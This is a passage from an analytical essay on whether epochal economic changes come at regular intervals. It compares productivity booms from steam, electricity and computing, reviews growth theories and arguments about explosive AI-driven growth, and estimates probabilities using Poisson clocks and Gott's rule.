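Part of computing's lead comes from better measurement. American statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, and nobody has done this for steam engines or electric motors. Crafts estimates that the adjustment adds a little under 0.2 percentage points a year to computing's contribution. Without it, computing's contribution before 1995 would still be well above steam's, but roughly equal to electricity's in 1899–1929.

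Computing contributed a lot to productivity growth, but productivity as a whole grew slowly because the rest of the economy contributed so little. According to the Cato Institute's *Understanding Growth Slowdown*, the industries that make information technology were only 2.5 percent of American output but produced the bulk of total factor productivity growth after the early 1970s. In the 1920s, by contrast, productivity growth had sped up in nearly every branch of manufacturing at once.

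### Are the delays getting shorter?

| | Steam (Britain) | Electricity (United States) | Computing (United States) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First working version | 1712, Newcomen's engine | 1867, practical dynamo | 1945, electronic computer |
| Version cheap or useful enough to spread | 1769, Watt's engine | 1882, Edison's power stations | 1971, microprocessor |
| Wide adoption | 1830, level with water power | About 1919, half of factory power | By 2000, networked computers in offices |
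| Peak effect on productivity | 1850–1870 | 1919–1929 | About 1995–2004 |
| Delay from first version to start of peak | 138 years | 52 years | 50 years |
| Delay from useful version to start of peak | 81 years | 37 years | 24 years |

Electricity raised productivity after a much shorter delay than steam, whichever starting point we choose. It is less clear that computing was faster than electricity. Its delay was a third shorter if we count from the microprocessor, but about the same if we count from the first machines. Only the change from steam to electricity therefore clearly supports the claim that technologies now take effect ever faster.

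The delays are also those of the countries that adopted each technology first. According to David and Wright, Japan electrified its factories with borrowed technology, and by 1930 electrification had gone further there than in the United States. Many of Japan's small workshops had never used steam. Later adopters could skip much of the work the pioneers had done to find out what the technology was good for.

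### The case for one special century

Gordon treats the gains from electricity as part of the wider transformation of American life between 1870 and 1970. In his account, digital technology has since transformed entertainment, communication and the handling of information, but has done much less for food, clothing, housing, transport and health.

The table, from Gordon (2018), *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?*, shows a large slowdown that has come in two steps. The paper compares years of similar unemployment so that booms and recessions don't distort the trend.

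| American growth, percent a year | 1920–1970 | 1970–2006 | 2006–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 2.82 | 1.75 | 0.97 |
| Output per person | 2.46 | 1.75 | 0.35 |

Even during the computer boom of 1994–2004, the digital economy's best decade, total factor productivity grew little more than half as fast as its average for 1920–1970. *Tech Slowdown Threatens the American Dream* (2016), an article on Gordon's book, gives his estimates of annual growth as 1.89 percent for 1920–1970, 0.57 percent for 1970–1994, 1.03 percent for 1994–2004, and 0.4 percent for the decade after that.

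The energy scholar Vaclav Smil dates the main technological break earlier. In *Creating the Twentieth Century* (2005), he argues that the years from 1867 to 1914 produced the most important cluster of technical advances in history, including electric power, the internal combustion engine and the synthesis of ammonia for fertiliser. That period ended before Gordon's fastest half-century began, but the two accounts are compatible because Smil dates the inventions and Gordon measures their later effect on productivity.

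deBoer's 2026 essay turns this history into a claim about frequency: bursts of change on that scale must be extraordinarily rare, so people who expect AI to bring another are expecting something very unusual.

Gordon's productivity figures alone do not show that such bursts are rare. They begin in 1890, and productivity grew fast in fifty of the next 125 years. Output per hour also grew no faster from 1890 to 1920 than it did after 1970, so the first half of the "special century" does not stand out on this measure. The case for rarity rests entirely on the millennia before 1770. Few historians dispute that living standards hardly grew then, but those societies had almost no organised research, so it is questionable whether their record is a good guide to how often a modern economy will produce such a burst.

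### Infant mortality

deBoer also relies on infant mortality, which captures something that output statistics miss. He puts the American rate at less than 10 deaths per 1,000 births by 1981. The official figure for that year was 11.93, according to the CDC's *Infant mortality rates, by infant age at death* (the CDC is the federal public health agency), and a year later it was still 11.52. His starting figure, for 1900, is impossible to check against a national count. The official series described in the NCHS's *Infant and neonatal mortality rates* starts in 1915, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Live Births, Deaths, Infant Deaths, and Maternal Deaths* (2003) notes that deaths for 1900 to 1930 cover only the states that registered them.

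Gordon makes a larger error in the same direction. He says infant mortality fell from 22 percent in 1890 to less than 1 percent after 1950, but the CDC's *Infant mortality rates, by race* gives 2.92 percent for 1950 and 2 percent for 1970.

These errors don't overturn the argument. If Gordon's figure for 1890 is about right, 200 more babies in every 1,000 survived their first year in 1970 than in 1890. The CDC reports an infant mortality rate of 5.52 per 1,000 for 2024, so the gain since 1970 is about 14 per 1,000. In absolute terms, nearly all of the improvement came during the special century.

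In proportional terms, however, the infant death rate fell faster after the special century, by 40 percent in eleven years compared with about a third in the previous twenty. Doctors and hospitals were improving faster than before at keeping babies alive, but there were far fewer deaths left to prevent.

### Replies to the special-century argument

Infant mortality is an example of saturation, one of the main replies to Gordon and deBoer. A household can get running water, electric light and an indoor toilet only once. When almost everyone has them, equally ingenious inventions will change daily life less. On this view, the slowdown after 1970 shows that the most urgent needs had been met, not that important inventions are rare. I think this considerably weakens deBoer's inference but leaves Gordon's forecast of slow growth intact, because needs already met will not produce the same gains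 again.

A second reply is that the boom after the Second World War lasted until about 1970, although the technologies behind it were by then more than half a century old. So rapid growth does not require a new founding technology, and slow growth doesn't mean that none has appeared. Some of the boom also had little to do with invention. VoxEU's *Distinguishing between secular stagnation and slow long-term growth* describes the "lucky breaks" that pulled the United States out of the gloom of the late 1930s: export orders doubled in the first winter of the war in Europe, and the government's share of spending in the economy had doubled before Pearl Harbor. If war and immigration policy helped to make the century special, its uniqueness is weaker evidence about technology.

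Others blame the statistics, which leave out much of the value of free services such as online search and maps. Gordon accepts that official figures miss a great deal, but argues that they missed more before 1970. They never counted most of the value of clean water, for example. The consumer price index did not cover cars before 1936, so it missed how much they had improved, whereas modern indices adjust for the quality of cars and computers.

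The slowdown was also so large that mismeasurement is unlikely to explain all of it. If output per hour had really kept growing at its 1920–1970 rate until 2006, true output that year would have been about 46 percent higher than the official figure, on top of whatever the statistics already missed in 1970. It is hard to believe that free digital services were worth nearly half of official output, especially in 2006, before most people had smartphones.

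The most important reply to deBoer is that his claim is about civilisation, but Gordon's data cover only the United States. Life expectancy, which Gordon compares across countries, shows the difference between the United States and the wider world.

| Life expectancy at birth | 1961 | 2015 | Years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 68.3 | 83.8 | 15.5 |
| Western Europe | 70.0 | 82.2 | 12.2 |
| United States | 70.3 | 78.7 | 8.4 |

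Japan started behind the United States and gained almost twice as many years of life expectancy, so some of the American slowdown must have causes specific to the United States. Gordon attributes part of it to inequality and to deaths from drugs, alcohol and suicide. In much of Asia, most families got electricity, piped water and modern medicine only after 1970, so their lives changed most during the period that deBoer calls boring. He could correctly answer that these countries were catching up with old inventions. This defends the claim that few founding technologies have appeared since 1970, but not the claim that life has changed little since then for people in general.

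### How long a boom lasts

Gordon and his critics disagree partly about what kind of technology computing is. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds, illustrated by the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope.

The light bulb made nearly all indoor work a little safer and more productive, but once every workplace had better lighting, it could raise productivity no further. If an invention makes workers 10 percent more productive and takes 20 years to spread, it adds about half a percentage point a year to growth for those 20 years and nothing afterwards, though output stays 10 percent higher.

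The dynamo is an example of a general-purpose technology. It brought a one-off gain by saving energy, then led to other gains, such as those from the redesigned factory. Each gain spread and then ran out, but they overlapped, so the boom lasted much longer than any one of them. The technology also kept getting cheaper and better, which made it worth using in new places. Such a boom can last for decades, and it ends when people run out of new uses.

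The microscope made research more productive. If a new instrument lets researchers raise an economy's productivity by 1.5 percent a year instead of 1 percent, the extra growth continues even after every laboratory owns the instrument. After 40 years, output is 22 percent higher than it would have been, and the gap is still widening. This assumes that discoveries do not become harder to make, which is a large assumption, since Gordon lists the falling productivity of researchers among the causes of the slowdown.

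Real inventions don't fit neatly into these categories. Baily and colleagues point out that demand for light bulbs led to the first central power stations, so the bulb's effects went beyond lighting. Railways may fit the light bulb category better. They added 0.16 percentage points a year to British growth in 1830–1850 and 0.26 in 1850–1870, but only 0.07 in 1870–1910, when the main lines were complete and investment had slowed. Gordon similarly treats the internet as a gain that most industries could make only once. Baily and colleagues instead give semiconductors as an example of a core technology that keeps improving. They think generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope.

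An invention like the light bulb or the dynamo raises growth for a time, but growth eventually falls back until another invention comes along. A tool like the microscope could shorten that gap because it helps people find the next invention. If computers or AI work this way, the average gap in the past will overstate the gap to come.

### Overlapping delays and separate waves

British steam power more than quadrupled between 1870 and 1907, long after the invention of the dynamo, although wave theories often suggest that one technology runs its course before the next takes over. Steam's contribution to growth fell only from 0.41 to 0.31 percentage points a year. Crafts therefore finds it implausible that British growth weakened in the late nineteenth century because steam was exhausted and electricity was not yet ready, as an older account held. He adds that the trend in overall productivity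 growth weakened only slightly, if at all.

Growth in any decade is thus a sum of contributions from technologies at different stages, some still spreading and others barely started. This makes the gap between two booms a poor measure of the gap between the inventions behind them. The two are related as follows:

gap between peaks = gap between inventions + second delay − first delay

Watt's engine came 113 years before Edison's power stations, which came 89 years before the microprocessor. The delay between the invention and the start of its productivity boom was 81 years for steam, 37 for electricity and 24 for computing. So although the gap between inventions shrank, the gap between the starts of the booms grew slightly, from 69 years between steam and electricity to 76 between electricity and computing.

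Inventions that arrive at regular intervals would still produce irregularly spaced booms if the delay between invention and boom changed. If three technologies arrive a century apart, with delays of 80, 40 and 20 years, their booms peak 60 and then 80 years apart. Someone who saw only the productivity figures would conclude that innovation was slowing down, even though the inventions came at a steady pace and each took effect sooner than the last.

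## Theories of why large changes would be spaced or bunched

If steadily paced inventions can produce irregular booms, a list of past gaps isn't enough to forecast the next one. A past gap predicts another of similar length only if whatever caused it is still present. Economists have several theories of the cause, which lead to very different forecasts.

### More people, more ideas

The best-known theory starts from the number of people. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, assumes that each person has the same small chance of inventing something and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. He also assumes that people have more children whenever income rises above subsistence, until crowding on the land brings it back down. In symbols, with A for technology, P for population and s for the share of output that depends on land:

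output = A × P^(1−s)

growth rate of A = g × P

growth rate of P = (growth rate of A) / s = g × P / s

Kremer considers one third a generous estimate of s. With that value, technology that is 1 percent better supports 3 percent more people. If 100 million people improve their technology by 0.01 percent a year, their population grows by 0.03 percent a year. By the time the population reaches 200 million, both rates have doubled. The first doubling of the population takes about 1,670 years, and the next takes half as long.

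On this theory, the wait for an improvement of any given size halves each time the population doubles, so the average gap is useless for forecasting.

Kremer tested the idea on five regions that had no contact with each other between about 10,000 BC and 1500. The more people a region had at the start, the better its technology was at the end, without exception. The rankings by population and technology would match by chance only once in 120 times. But *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) points out that Eurasia may also have started with better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, which would help to produce the same order.

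In the richest countries, this feedback loop broke around 1880, when birth rates fell and extra output went into machines and schooling instead of children. Alexander argues in Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) that this was a poor substitute, because machines such as tractors can't invent things. After that, there was no reason to expect the gaps between large changes to keep shrinking.

### Minimum scale

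In another family of theories, some ways of producing things become worthwhile only when an economy is large, dense or productive enough. Suppose a canal takes 1,000 sacks of grain a year to maintain and saves each household one sack a year. A village of 250 households would lose more grain than it saved, and would have to double in size twice to break even. That would take about 1,400 years at 0.1 percent annual growth and 70 years at 2 percent.

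The economic historian Robert Allen explains the industrial revolution along these lines. Expanding trade made English wages unusually high, and England had cheap coal, so machines that burned fuel to save labour were profitable there when they would have lost money almost anywhere else. Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott built a formal version in 2002, which Davidson cites as an example of a step-change theory. Their economy begins with a technology that depends heavily on land, while a second technology that needs much less land improves for centuries without anyone using it. Once the second technology becomes profitable, firms switch to it and growth jumps.

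A threshold can explain why a sudden change follows a long quiet stretch, but it is little help in predicting the next change. If each threshold lay at a similar multiple of the output at the previous one, the gaps would span a similar number of doublings of output and would shrink in years as growth sped up. This is roughly Hanson's forecasting rule. But the theory doesn't require thresholds to be evenly spaced, and Hansen and Prescott's model has only two technologies, so it can produce only one jump.

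In 2020 Roodman remarked that he had seen no parsimonious theory of episodic growth, meaning a few equations whose solutions come in bursts. Some theories do produce a single burst. *Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 1998) describes one economy moving from stagnation near subsistence, through a period when population and income both rise, to modern growth with small families. The change arises within the model, as a growing population speeds up technological change, which eventually leads parents to have fewer children.

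Later attempts add at most one more episode. Davidson describes a 2020 model by Jakub Growiec that divides all inputs into hardware, which supplies physical action, and software, which supplies instructions. The model covers pre-modern growth, the industrial revolution and a digital revolution that has barely begun. This is closer to what Roodman wanted, but a model that assigns a separate mechanism to each known episode can't be used to predict when an unknown one will arrive.

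Christiano, in his exchange with Garfinkel, offered a simpler mechanism for sudden change. Total food is the food people find plus the food they farm. If the farmed portion increases faster, it will be too small to notice for a long time and then quickly become most of the total. He thought this was a reasonable explanation for the shift to farming, but he knew of no equally convincing one for industry, for which he thought historians had far too many explanations.

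### Slumps before booms

In a 1990s model by the economists Elhanan Helpman and Manuel Trajtenberg, a new general-purpose technology is useless until firms have developed components that work with it. Workers leave production to develop these components, so output falls. Once there are enough components, producers switch to the new technology and output rises.

In a simple case of the model, output equals the quality of the technology, times the number of components, times the number of workers making them. Suppose the old technology has a quality of 1 and 100 components, so 1,000 workers produce 100,000 units. A new technology arrives with a quality of 2 and no components. If 100 workers leave production to develop components for it, output drops to 90,000. Producers switch when the new technology has 50 components, because each worker can then produce as much with it (2 × 50) as with the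 old one (1 × 100). Output then climbs, reaching 200,000 when the new technology has 100 components and the 100 workers have returned to production.

Helpman and Trajtenberg's model gives a reason for booms to come in separate episodes even when research never stops. It does not explain how far apart the booms are, because it is built on the assumption that new technologies arrive at fixed intervals. Citing it as evidence for a regular gap would therefore be circular.

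The size of the slump is also doubtful. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt objected in 1998 that only about 2.5 percent of the workforce did research, so moving workers into research could hardly lower national output by more than a fraction of a percent. They also thought the slump came too early in the model, since real technologies often take decades to affect the economy at all. Crafts found no clear slump in Britain between steam and electricity.

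### Ideas that get harder to find

In Kremer's simplest equation, a given number of people improves technology at the same percentage rate in any century. Modern evidence is against this. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that keeping up Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found similar declines in research productivity for crops and medicines. For the American economy as a whole, they estimated that research effort must double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

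One more number in Kremer's equation allows for this:

growth rate of A = g × P / A^d

If d is zero, ideas never get harder to find. The larger d is, the more each improvement in technology slows the next. When the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, technology grows at that rate divided by d. Bloom and colleagues' figures for the American economy imply a d of about 3.1, so technology improves by about 1.3 percent a year if the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year, and by about 0.3 percent if it grows by 1 percent.

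The main theoretical case for longer gaps is that rich countries have kept economic growth roughly constant by adding researchers, which they can't do forever with populations that are growing more slowly or shrinking. Davidson puts about 75 percent probability on the view that modern economic growth ultimately comes from population growth, and he expects economic growth to slow this century unless AI changes that. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) draws a second reason for pessimism from work by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, which is that an industry with little innovation can hold back every industry that depends on it.

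In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), Teresa Fort and colleagues argue that American firms' researchers have become more productive at generating patents, and that much of the slowdown in growth is unrelated to patenting. Patents are a poor measure of ideas, so this evidence is not enough for me to reject Bloom and colleagues' conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find. But it does suggest that some of the slowdown attributed to harder research comes from problems elsewhere in the economy.

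The chip figures can also be read more optimistically. Research got harder both in chips and across the economy, but extra effort brought far more progress in chips. The number of chip researchers grew 18-fold, or about four doublings, while chip density doubled about 20 times over the same period. Each doubling of research effort therefore went with about five doublings of density. Across the economy, a doubling of effort yields only about a third of a doubling of technology.

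Kremer's account of the distant past is also weaker if ideas get harder to find. In his model, population growth is proportional to population raised to the power 1 − s × d, which an earlier section called B. If s, land's share, is one third and d is 3.1, B is almost exactly zero and growth never accelerates. With the same d but a land share of 0.1, which Kremer uses in a version of the model that includes capital, B is about 0.7 and growth accelerates strongly. Perhaps ancient ideas were easier to find than modern ones. The theory predicts shrinking gaps only for some plausible values of s and d, and nobody can measure either for 5000 BC.

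### AI as a replacement for population growth

In these theories, AI could restore the broken feedback loop. Davidson imagines robots that can do any task a person can do, for less money. More output could then lead to more workers, as it did before 1880, but the new workers would be built in factories. More ideas would lead to more output, more output to more AI workers, and more workers to more ideas. Davidson argues that because growth accelerated when human population growth completed this loop, we should by default expect it to accelerate when AI workers complete it.

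He defines explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year in gross world product, about ten times the recent rate. He answers the objection that growth has never been this fast by pointing out that today's growth was once unprecedented too. In Roodman's series, annual growth first passed 0.03 percent around 5000 BC, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900.

In 2021, Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at over 10 percent. He multiplied a chance of more than 30 percent that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time by a chance of more than one in three that it would then cause explosive growth. AI has improved so much since that the second estimate is now more useful than the first.

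Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. Their main argument comes down to an inequality:

1/d + β > 1

β is the percentage by which output rises when every input that money can buy more of, including AI workers, rises by 1 percent. If we could copy every factory with everything in it, β would be 1. Bloom and colleagues' figures give a 1/d of 0.32, so growth accelerates if β is above 0.68. The same condition applies in Kremer's farming economy, where growth accelerates if land's share is below 0.32. The growing difficulty of finding ideas is therefore not enough to stop the loop unless land, energy or some other input that money can't buy more of accounts for about a third of production.

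Their second argument does not depend on new ideas. They estimated that computing power equivalent to one worker would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices, assuming that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, an economy that invested about a fifth of its output could grow by 30 percent a year simply by adding AI workers. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, the argument fails at those prices, though computing keeps getting cheaper.

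### Regulation and physical limits

Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the gains from AI would be so large and the restrictions would have to hold across the world for decades. They cite England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the industrial revolution. Smugglers defeated the bans, and Parliament had repealed them by the 1840s. This example is weaker than it looks, because keeping machines from foreigners is much harder than restricting AI in a country's own hospitals and courts. Nuclear power is a closer parallel to domestic restrictions, and many countries have held it back for decades. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that governments will treat AI more like nuclear weapons, which they compete to have.

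Physical limits would eventually stop explosive growth, but they might not keep it from starting. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar energy as people use, and that cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 percent of habitable land. Even if output required a proportional amount of built-up land, it could grow more than 60-fold before habitable land ran out, which would take about 16 years at 30 percent a year.

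They also try to estimate how often new limits appear. World growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the farming era and has met one major bottleneck, the fall in birth rates. From this they derive a 40 percent chance that another bottleneck will appear before growth speeds up another tenfold. They lower that estimate after looking at particular candidates. The 40 percent figure is weak because it rests on a single case.

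### Weak links

The objection that economists take most seriously concerns tasks that AI can't do. If a restaurant's kitchen became infinitely fast, the restaurant could still serve only as many people as its waiters could manage. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks weak links. They estimate that if American firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened. The reason is that machines improve much faster than people do, so the benefit comes from moving tasks from people to machines. (They measured which tasks had been automated by asking ChatGPT, a step they call heroic.)

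How much weak links limit output depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, the scarcest task alone determines output, and at 1 or above, no task is essential. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 and calculate that infinitely productive AI doing all cognitive work, about a third of the economy, would raise output by only 18 percent.

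That figure is low partly because their calculation leaves everyone else's work unchanged. In Erdil and Besiroglu's version, the people and equipment that AI replaces move to the remaining tasks, and the gain at the same elasticity is nearly 80 percent. An office worker can't become an electrician overnight, so the short-run gain is probably nearer the lower figure. The gap between the two estimates grows as automation spreads. If machines did 90 percent of tasks at almost no cost and everyone moved to the remaining tasks, output would rise about 27-fold at an elasticity of 0.3 and 100-fold at 0.5.

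A 27-fold rise would mean growth of 39 percent a year if it took ten years, but only about 4 percent if it took eighty. Whether people would call the result an explosion therefore depends more on the speed of automation than on the elasticity.

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, if machines across the economy keep improving as fast as they have in American business generally, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. If they improve as fast as machines have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) gives Jones's fastest case as 13 percent growth by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then, believing that automation will come sooner than Jones assumes.

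Jones and Tonetti ran their slower simulation for three cases. Growth eventually explodes if all tasks are eventually automated, climbs steadily if nearly all are, and falls to a low rate if a few always need people. Yet the three paths look the same for about 75 years, so a long quiet stretch in the data would not help tell which of these futures was coming.

### When only research is automated

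AI companies may automate their own research long before robots can rewire a house. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude from a literature review that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically in almost any model, while automating research alone might not. Without the extra factories and workers that contribute to Erdil and Besiroglu's loop, research accelerates only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the technology that does the research.

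The economy-wide figure of 0.32 is far below that threshold, but AI research may be above it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates by Ho and Whitfill of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If those returns lasted and no other constraint slowed progress, full automation would make AI progress ten times faster within about a year and a half. Those are big assumptions. For example, AI researchers need computers to run experiments, and adding researchers will help much less if computers run short.

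*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of progress that such estimates can conflate. A more capable model can do more kinds of research, while a more efficient one lets a company run more copies on the same chips, the equivalent of population growth in Kremer's model. Without gains in efficiency, the number of AI researchers stays fixed and growth can't continue even at a constant exponential rate. But unless models also become more capable, people still have to do part of the work and become the limiting factor.

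*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough, which is what Jones and Tonetti doubt. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) adds another difficulty, which is that picking out the good ideas costs more as ideas accumulate. In that model, growth takes off if new ideas arrive faster than the cost of checking them rises, and fades otherwise.

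Most of these theories, then, give no support to a fixed gap in calendar years.

| Theory | What it implies about the next gap |
|---|---|
| More people produce more ideas, and more output feeds more people | Shorter gaps while the loop works, which it stopped doing in rich countries around 1880 |
| A new kind of growth needs a minimum scale | No fixed gap in years; shorter gaps if growth is faster and thresholds are evenly spaced in doublings |
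| Each general-purpose technology causes a slump and then a boom (Helpman and Trajtenberg) | A fixed gap, but only because the model assumes one |
| Ideas get harder to find | Longer gaps, unless research effort grows faster |
| AI replaces workers and restores the loop (Davidson; Erdil and Besiroglu) | Shorter gaps, until land, energy or another limit binds |
| Weak links slow automation (Jones and Tonetti) | No fixed gap; a long, slow acceleration that may end in an explosion or fade |

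## Turning historical gaps into a probability

A forecaster can add the usual gap to the date of the last epochal change only if a theory guarantees a fixed gap. Otherwise, the common approach is to estimate a rate, which is the number of changes per unit of some measure such as time, and convert it into a probability. The worked example here is the probability, within the next 50 years, of a change on the scale of farming or industry. This excludes smaller changes like electricity and computers, because farming and industry raised the growth rate of the whole world economy.

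### From a rate to a chance

Suppose an event has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, whatever happened the year before. The chance of 50 years without one is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times, or 60.5 percent, so the chance of at least one is 39.5 percent. Adding 1 percent fifty times would give 50 percent, which is too high because it counts a future with two events twice.

Dividing the years into ever smaller pieces leads to the formula for a Poisson process, in which e is about 2.718:

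chance of at least one event = 1 − e^(−rate × time)

A rate of 0.01 a year gives a 39.3 percent chance of at least one event in 50 years. When the rate multiplied by the time is small, the chance is almost equal to that product.

A Poisson process is memoryless, meaning that the chance of an event doesn't depend on how long ago the last one happened. If the rate is one event per century, the chance of an event in the next 50 years is 39 percent on the day after an event and still 39 percent after 300 quiet years.

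Other patterns with the same average gap of 100 years behave differently. In the regular pattern below, the gaps have a standard deviation of 20 years. In the clustered pattern, half the gaps average 20 years and half average 180.

| Pattern | Chance of an event within 50 years, just after the last one | The same chance after 100 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (Poisson) | 39% | 39% |
| Regular | Under 1% | 99% |
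| Clustered | 58% | 25% |

A long wait makes the next event more likely if events come at regular intervals, but if they cluster, it suggests that the cluster is over. The only complete gap is the one between farming and industry, and a single gap can't show which pattern applies. Smaller innovations seem to cluster without a regular rhythm, but they may be a poor guide to changes of this size. The Poisson process, which assumes that the length of the wait makes no difference, is therefore a convenient default that history has not confirmed.

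The lack of memory also depends on knowing the rate. A forecaster who is unsure of the rate should take a long quiet stretch as a sign that it is low.

### Farming and industry on four clocks

To calculate a rate, we need a clock, the unit in which we count opportunities for a change. We divide the number of events, two, by the number of units that have passed so far, multiply that rate by the number of units expected in the next 50 years, and put the result into the Poisson formula to get a probability.

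| Clock | Amount so far | Amount in the next 50 years | Expected events | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years since *Homo sapiens* appeared | 300,000 | 50 | 0.0003 | 0.03% |
| Calendar years since just before farming | 12,000 | 50 | 0.008 | 0.8% |
| Human births | 117 billion | 6.5 billion | 0.11 | About 10% |
| Doublings of world output since 10,000 BC | 16 | 2.1 | 0.27 | 23% |

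The 117 billion figure is a common demographic estimate, and 6.5 billion is based on about 130 million births a year. Roodman's output series rises about 46,000-fold between 10,000 BC and 2019, or 15.5 doublings, and growth since then brings the total close to 16. At 3 percent annual growth, the economy doubles about every 23 years.

The answers differ so much because 50 years is a very different share of the past on each clock. It is 1/6,000 of 300,000 years and 1/240 of 12,000 years. About 1/18 as many births should occur in the next 50 years as in all of history so far, and more than 1/8 as many doublings of output. The expected number of events is twice the share.

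The doublings clock also requires a forecast of growth. If growth is 2 percent a year instead of 3, the chance falls from 23 to 16 percent. If the forecaster assumes that AI will speed up growth, more doublings fit into 50 years and the chance rises, but that assumes part of what the calculation was supposed to predict.

Another weakness is that two of the clocks start just before farming. If a starting point was chosen because of an event, that event shouldn't be counted. With industry as the only event, the 12,000-year clock gives 0.4 percent and the doublings clock about 12 percent. Another correction is to start the doublings clock much earlier. Hanson's hunting era adds about nine doublings, and the chance is then about 16 percent with both farming and industry counted.

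### Reasons to prefer one clock

Calendar years are the right unit for measuring the gaps if opportunities for change arise at a pace that people don't affect. Farming may be an example, since it followed the end of the last ice age, when the climate became warmer and steadier. But a constant rate over all 300,000 years fits the record badly. If each event were equally likely to fall anywhere in that period, the chance of both falling in the last 12,000 years would be 4 percent of 4 percent, or one in 625.

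Counting births instead of years makes sense if more people have more ideas. The last half-century is strong evidence against counting research hours instead, even though doing so would account for how little chance most people in the past had to invent anything. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021) uses an estimate that the effective number of American researchers grew by 4.3 percent a year from 1930 to 2014. If the total amount of research had always grown at that rate, people would have done about seven times as much research in the past 50 years as in all earlier history. Even one epochal change before 1976 would then lead us to expect about seven since, but there have been none.

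Counting doublings of research, or of output, avoids this problem. This treats each doubling as equally likely to bring a new growth mode, however much more work the later ones take, which allows for ideas getting harder to find. A forecaster using this method in 1976 would have put the chance of a new growth mode by 2026 at between a quarter and a third, so the lack of one is only slight evidence against the method.

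Davidson shows that a forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends heavily on how past years are weighted. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. If people have been trying to automate their work since about 5000 BC, and each year since then counts equally as one failed attempt, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 0.22 percent, even on fairly generous assumptions about how hard it is. Davidson then gave ancient years less weight, using world population, economic growth or technological progress in turn. The seven millennia before 1956 then counted as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the chance rose to between 4 and 5 percent.

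These arguments favour clocks that run faster in modern times. They don't determine how much faster, so the choice between 10 and 23 percent is a matter of judgement.

### How little two events reveal

Even forecasters who agree on a clock can't estimate the rate of events precisely from only two. If the true rate implied an average of 0.36 events over the whole record, there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing two or more. If it implied an average of 6.3, there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing two or fewer. These two rates are the limits of a 90 percent confidence interval, and the upper limit is about 18 times the lower.

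On the 12,000-year clock, that interval gives a 0.15 to 2.6 percent chance for the next 50 years. The range is 2 to 30 percent on the births clock and 5 to 57 percent on the doublings clock. Better archaeology would hardly narrow these ranges, because the uncertainty comes from the number of events, not their dates. The choice of clock matters even more, since switching from calendar years to doublings over the same 12,000 years raises the central estimate 28-fold.

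### Gott's rule

In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), the astrophysicist Gott proposed a way to forecast how long something will last from its age alone. He assumes that we observe it at no special moment, so we are equally likely to be at any point in its lifespan.

Suppose the industrial era began 250 years ago. It can end within the next 50 years only if its total length is under 300 years, which means that at least five-sixths of it has already passed. The chance that we are in the last sixth is one in six. With T as the age so far and t as the period ahead:

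chance of ending within t years = t / (T + t) = 50 / 300 = 17%

*Against the Copernicans* (2007), a blog post critical of the method, gives the general version. The chance that the future lasts between a and b times as long as the past is 1/(a + 1) − 1/(b + 1). This formula gives the industrial era an even chance of lasting at least another 250 years, and a 95 percent chance of having between 6 and 9,750 years left. The 17 percent figure seems precise only because it leaves out the width of that interval.

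The chance also depends on the date we choose for the start of industry. It is about 11 percent if we count from 1600, when English productivity started to grow, and 29 percent if we count from 1903, one of Hanson's dates.

Gott tested his 95 percent formula on the 313 world leaders who were in power on 27 May 1993, the day his paper appeared. He reports a success rate of 94.55 percent in *Space Longevity*, with one case undecided. The formula should work well on average across such a large group, because the date had nothing to do with the leaders' careers. It can still be badly wrong for a particular leader, such as one who has just begun a fixed four-year term.

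Davidson gives the example of a building that has been standing for a month. Gott's reasoning gives it an even chance of coming down within another month, although we know that most buildings last for decades. The rule is most reasonable when we know almost nothing about how long such things last. We know nearly as little about growth modes, though one relevant case, the farming era, lasted thousands of years.

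Monton and Roush (2001), in *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, object that Gott assumes without justification that humanity will not last forever. Applying his rule to the industrial era likewise requires assuming that the era must end. It could end in collapse, permanent stagnation or a faster mode of growth, so the 17 percent has to cover all three outcomes.

### Laplace's rule

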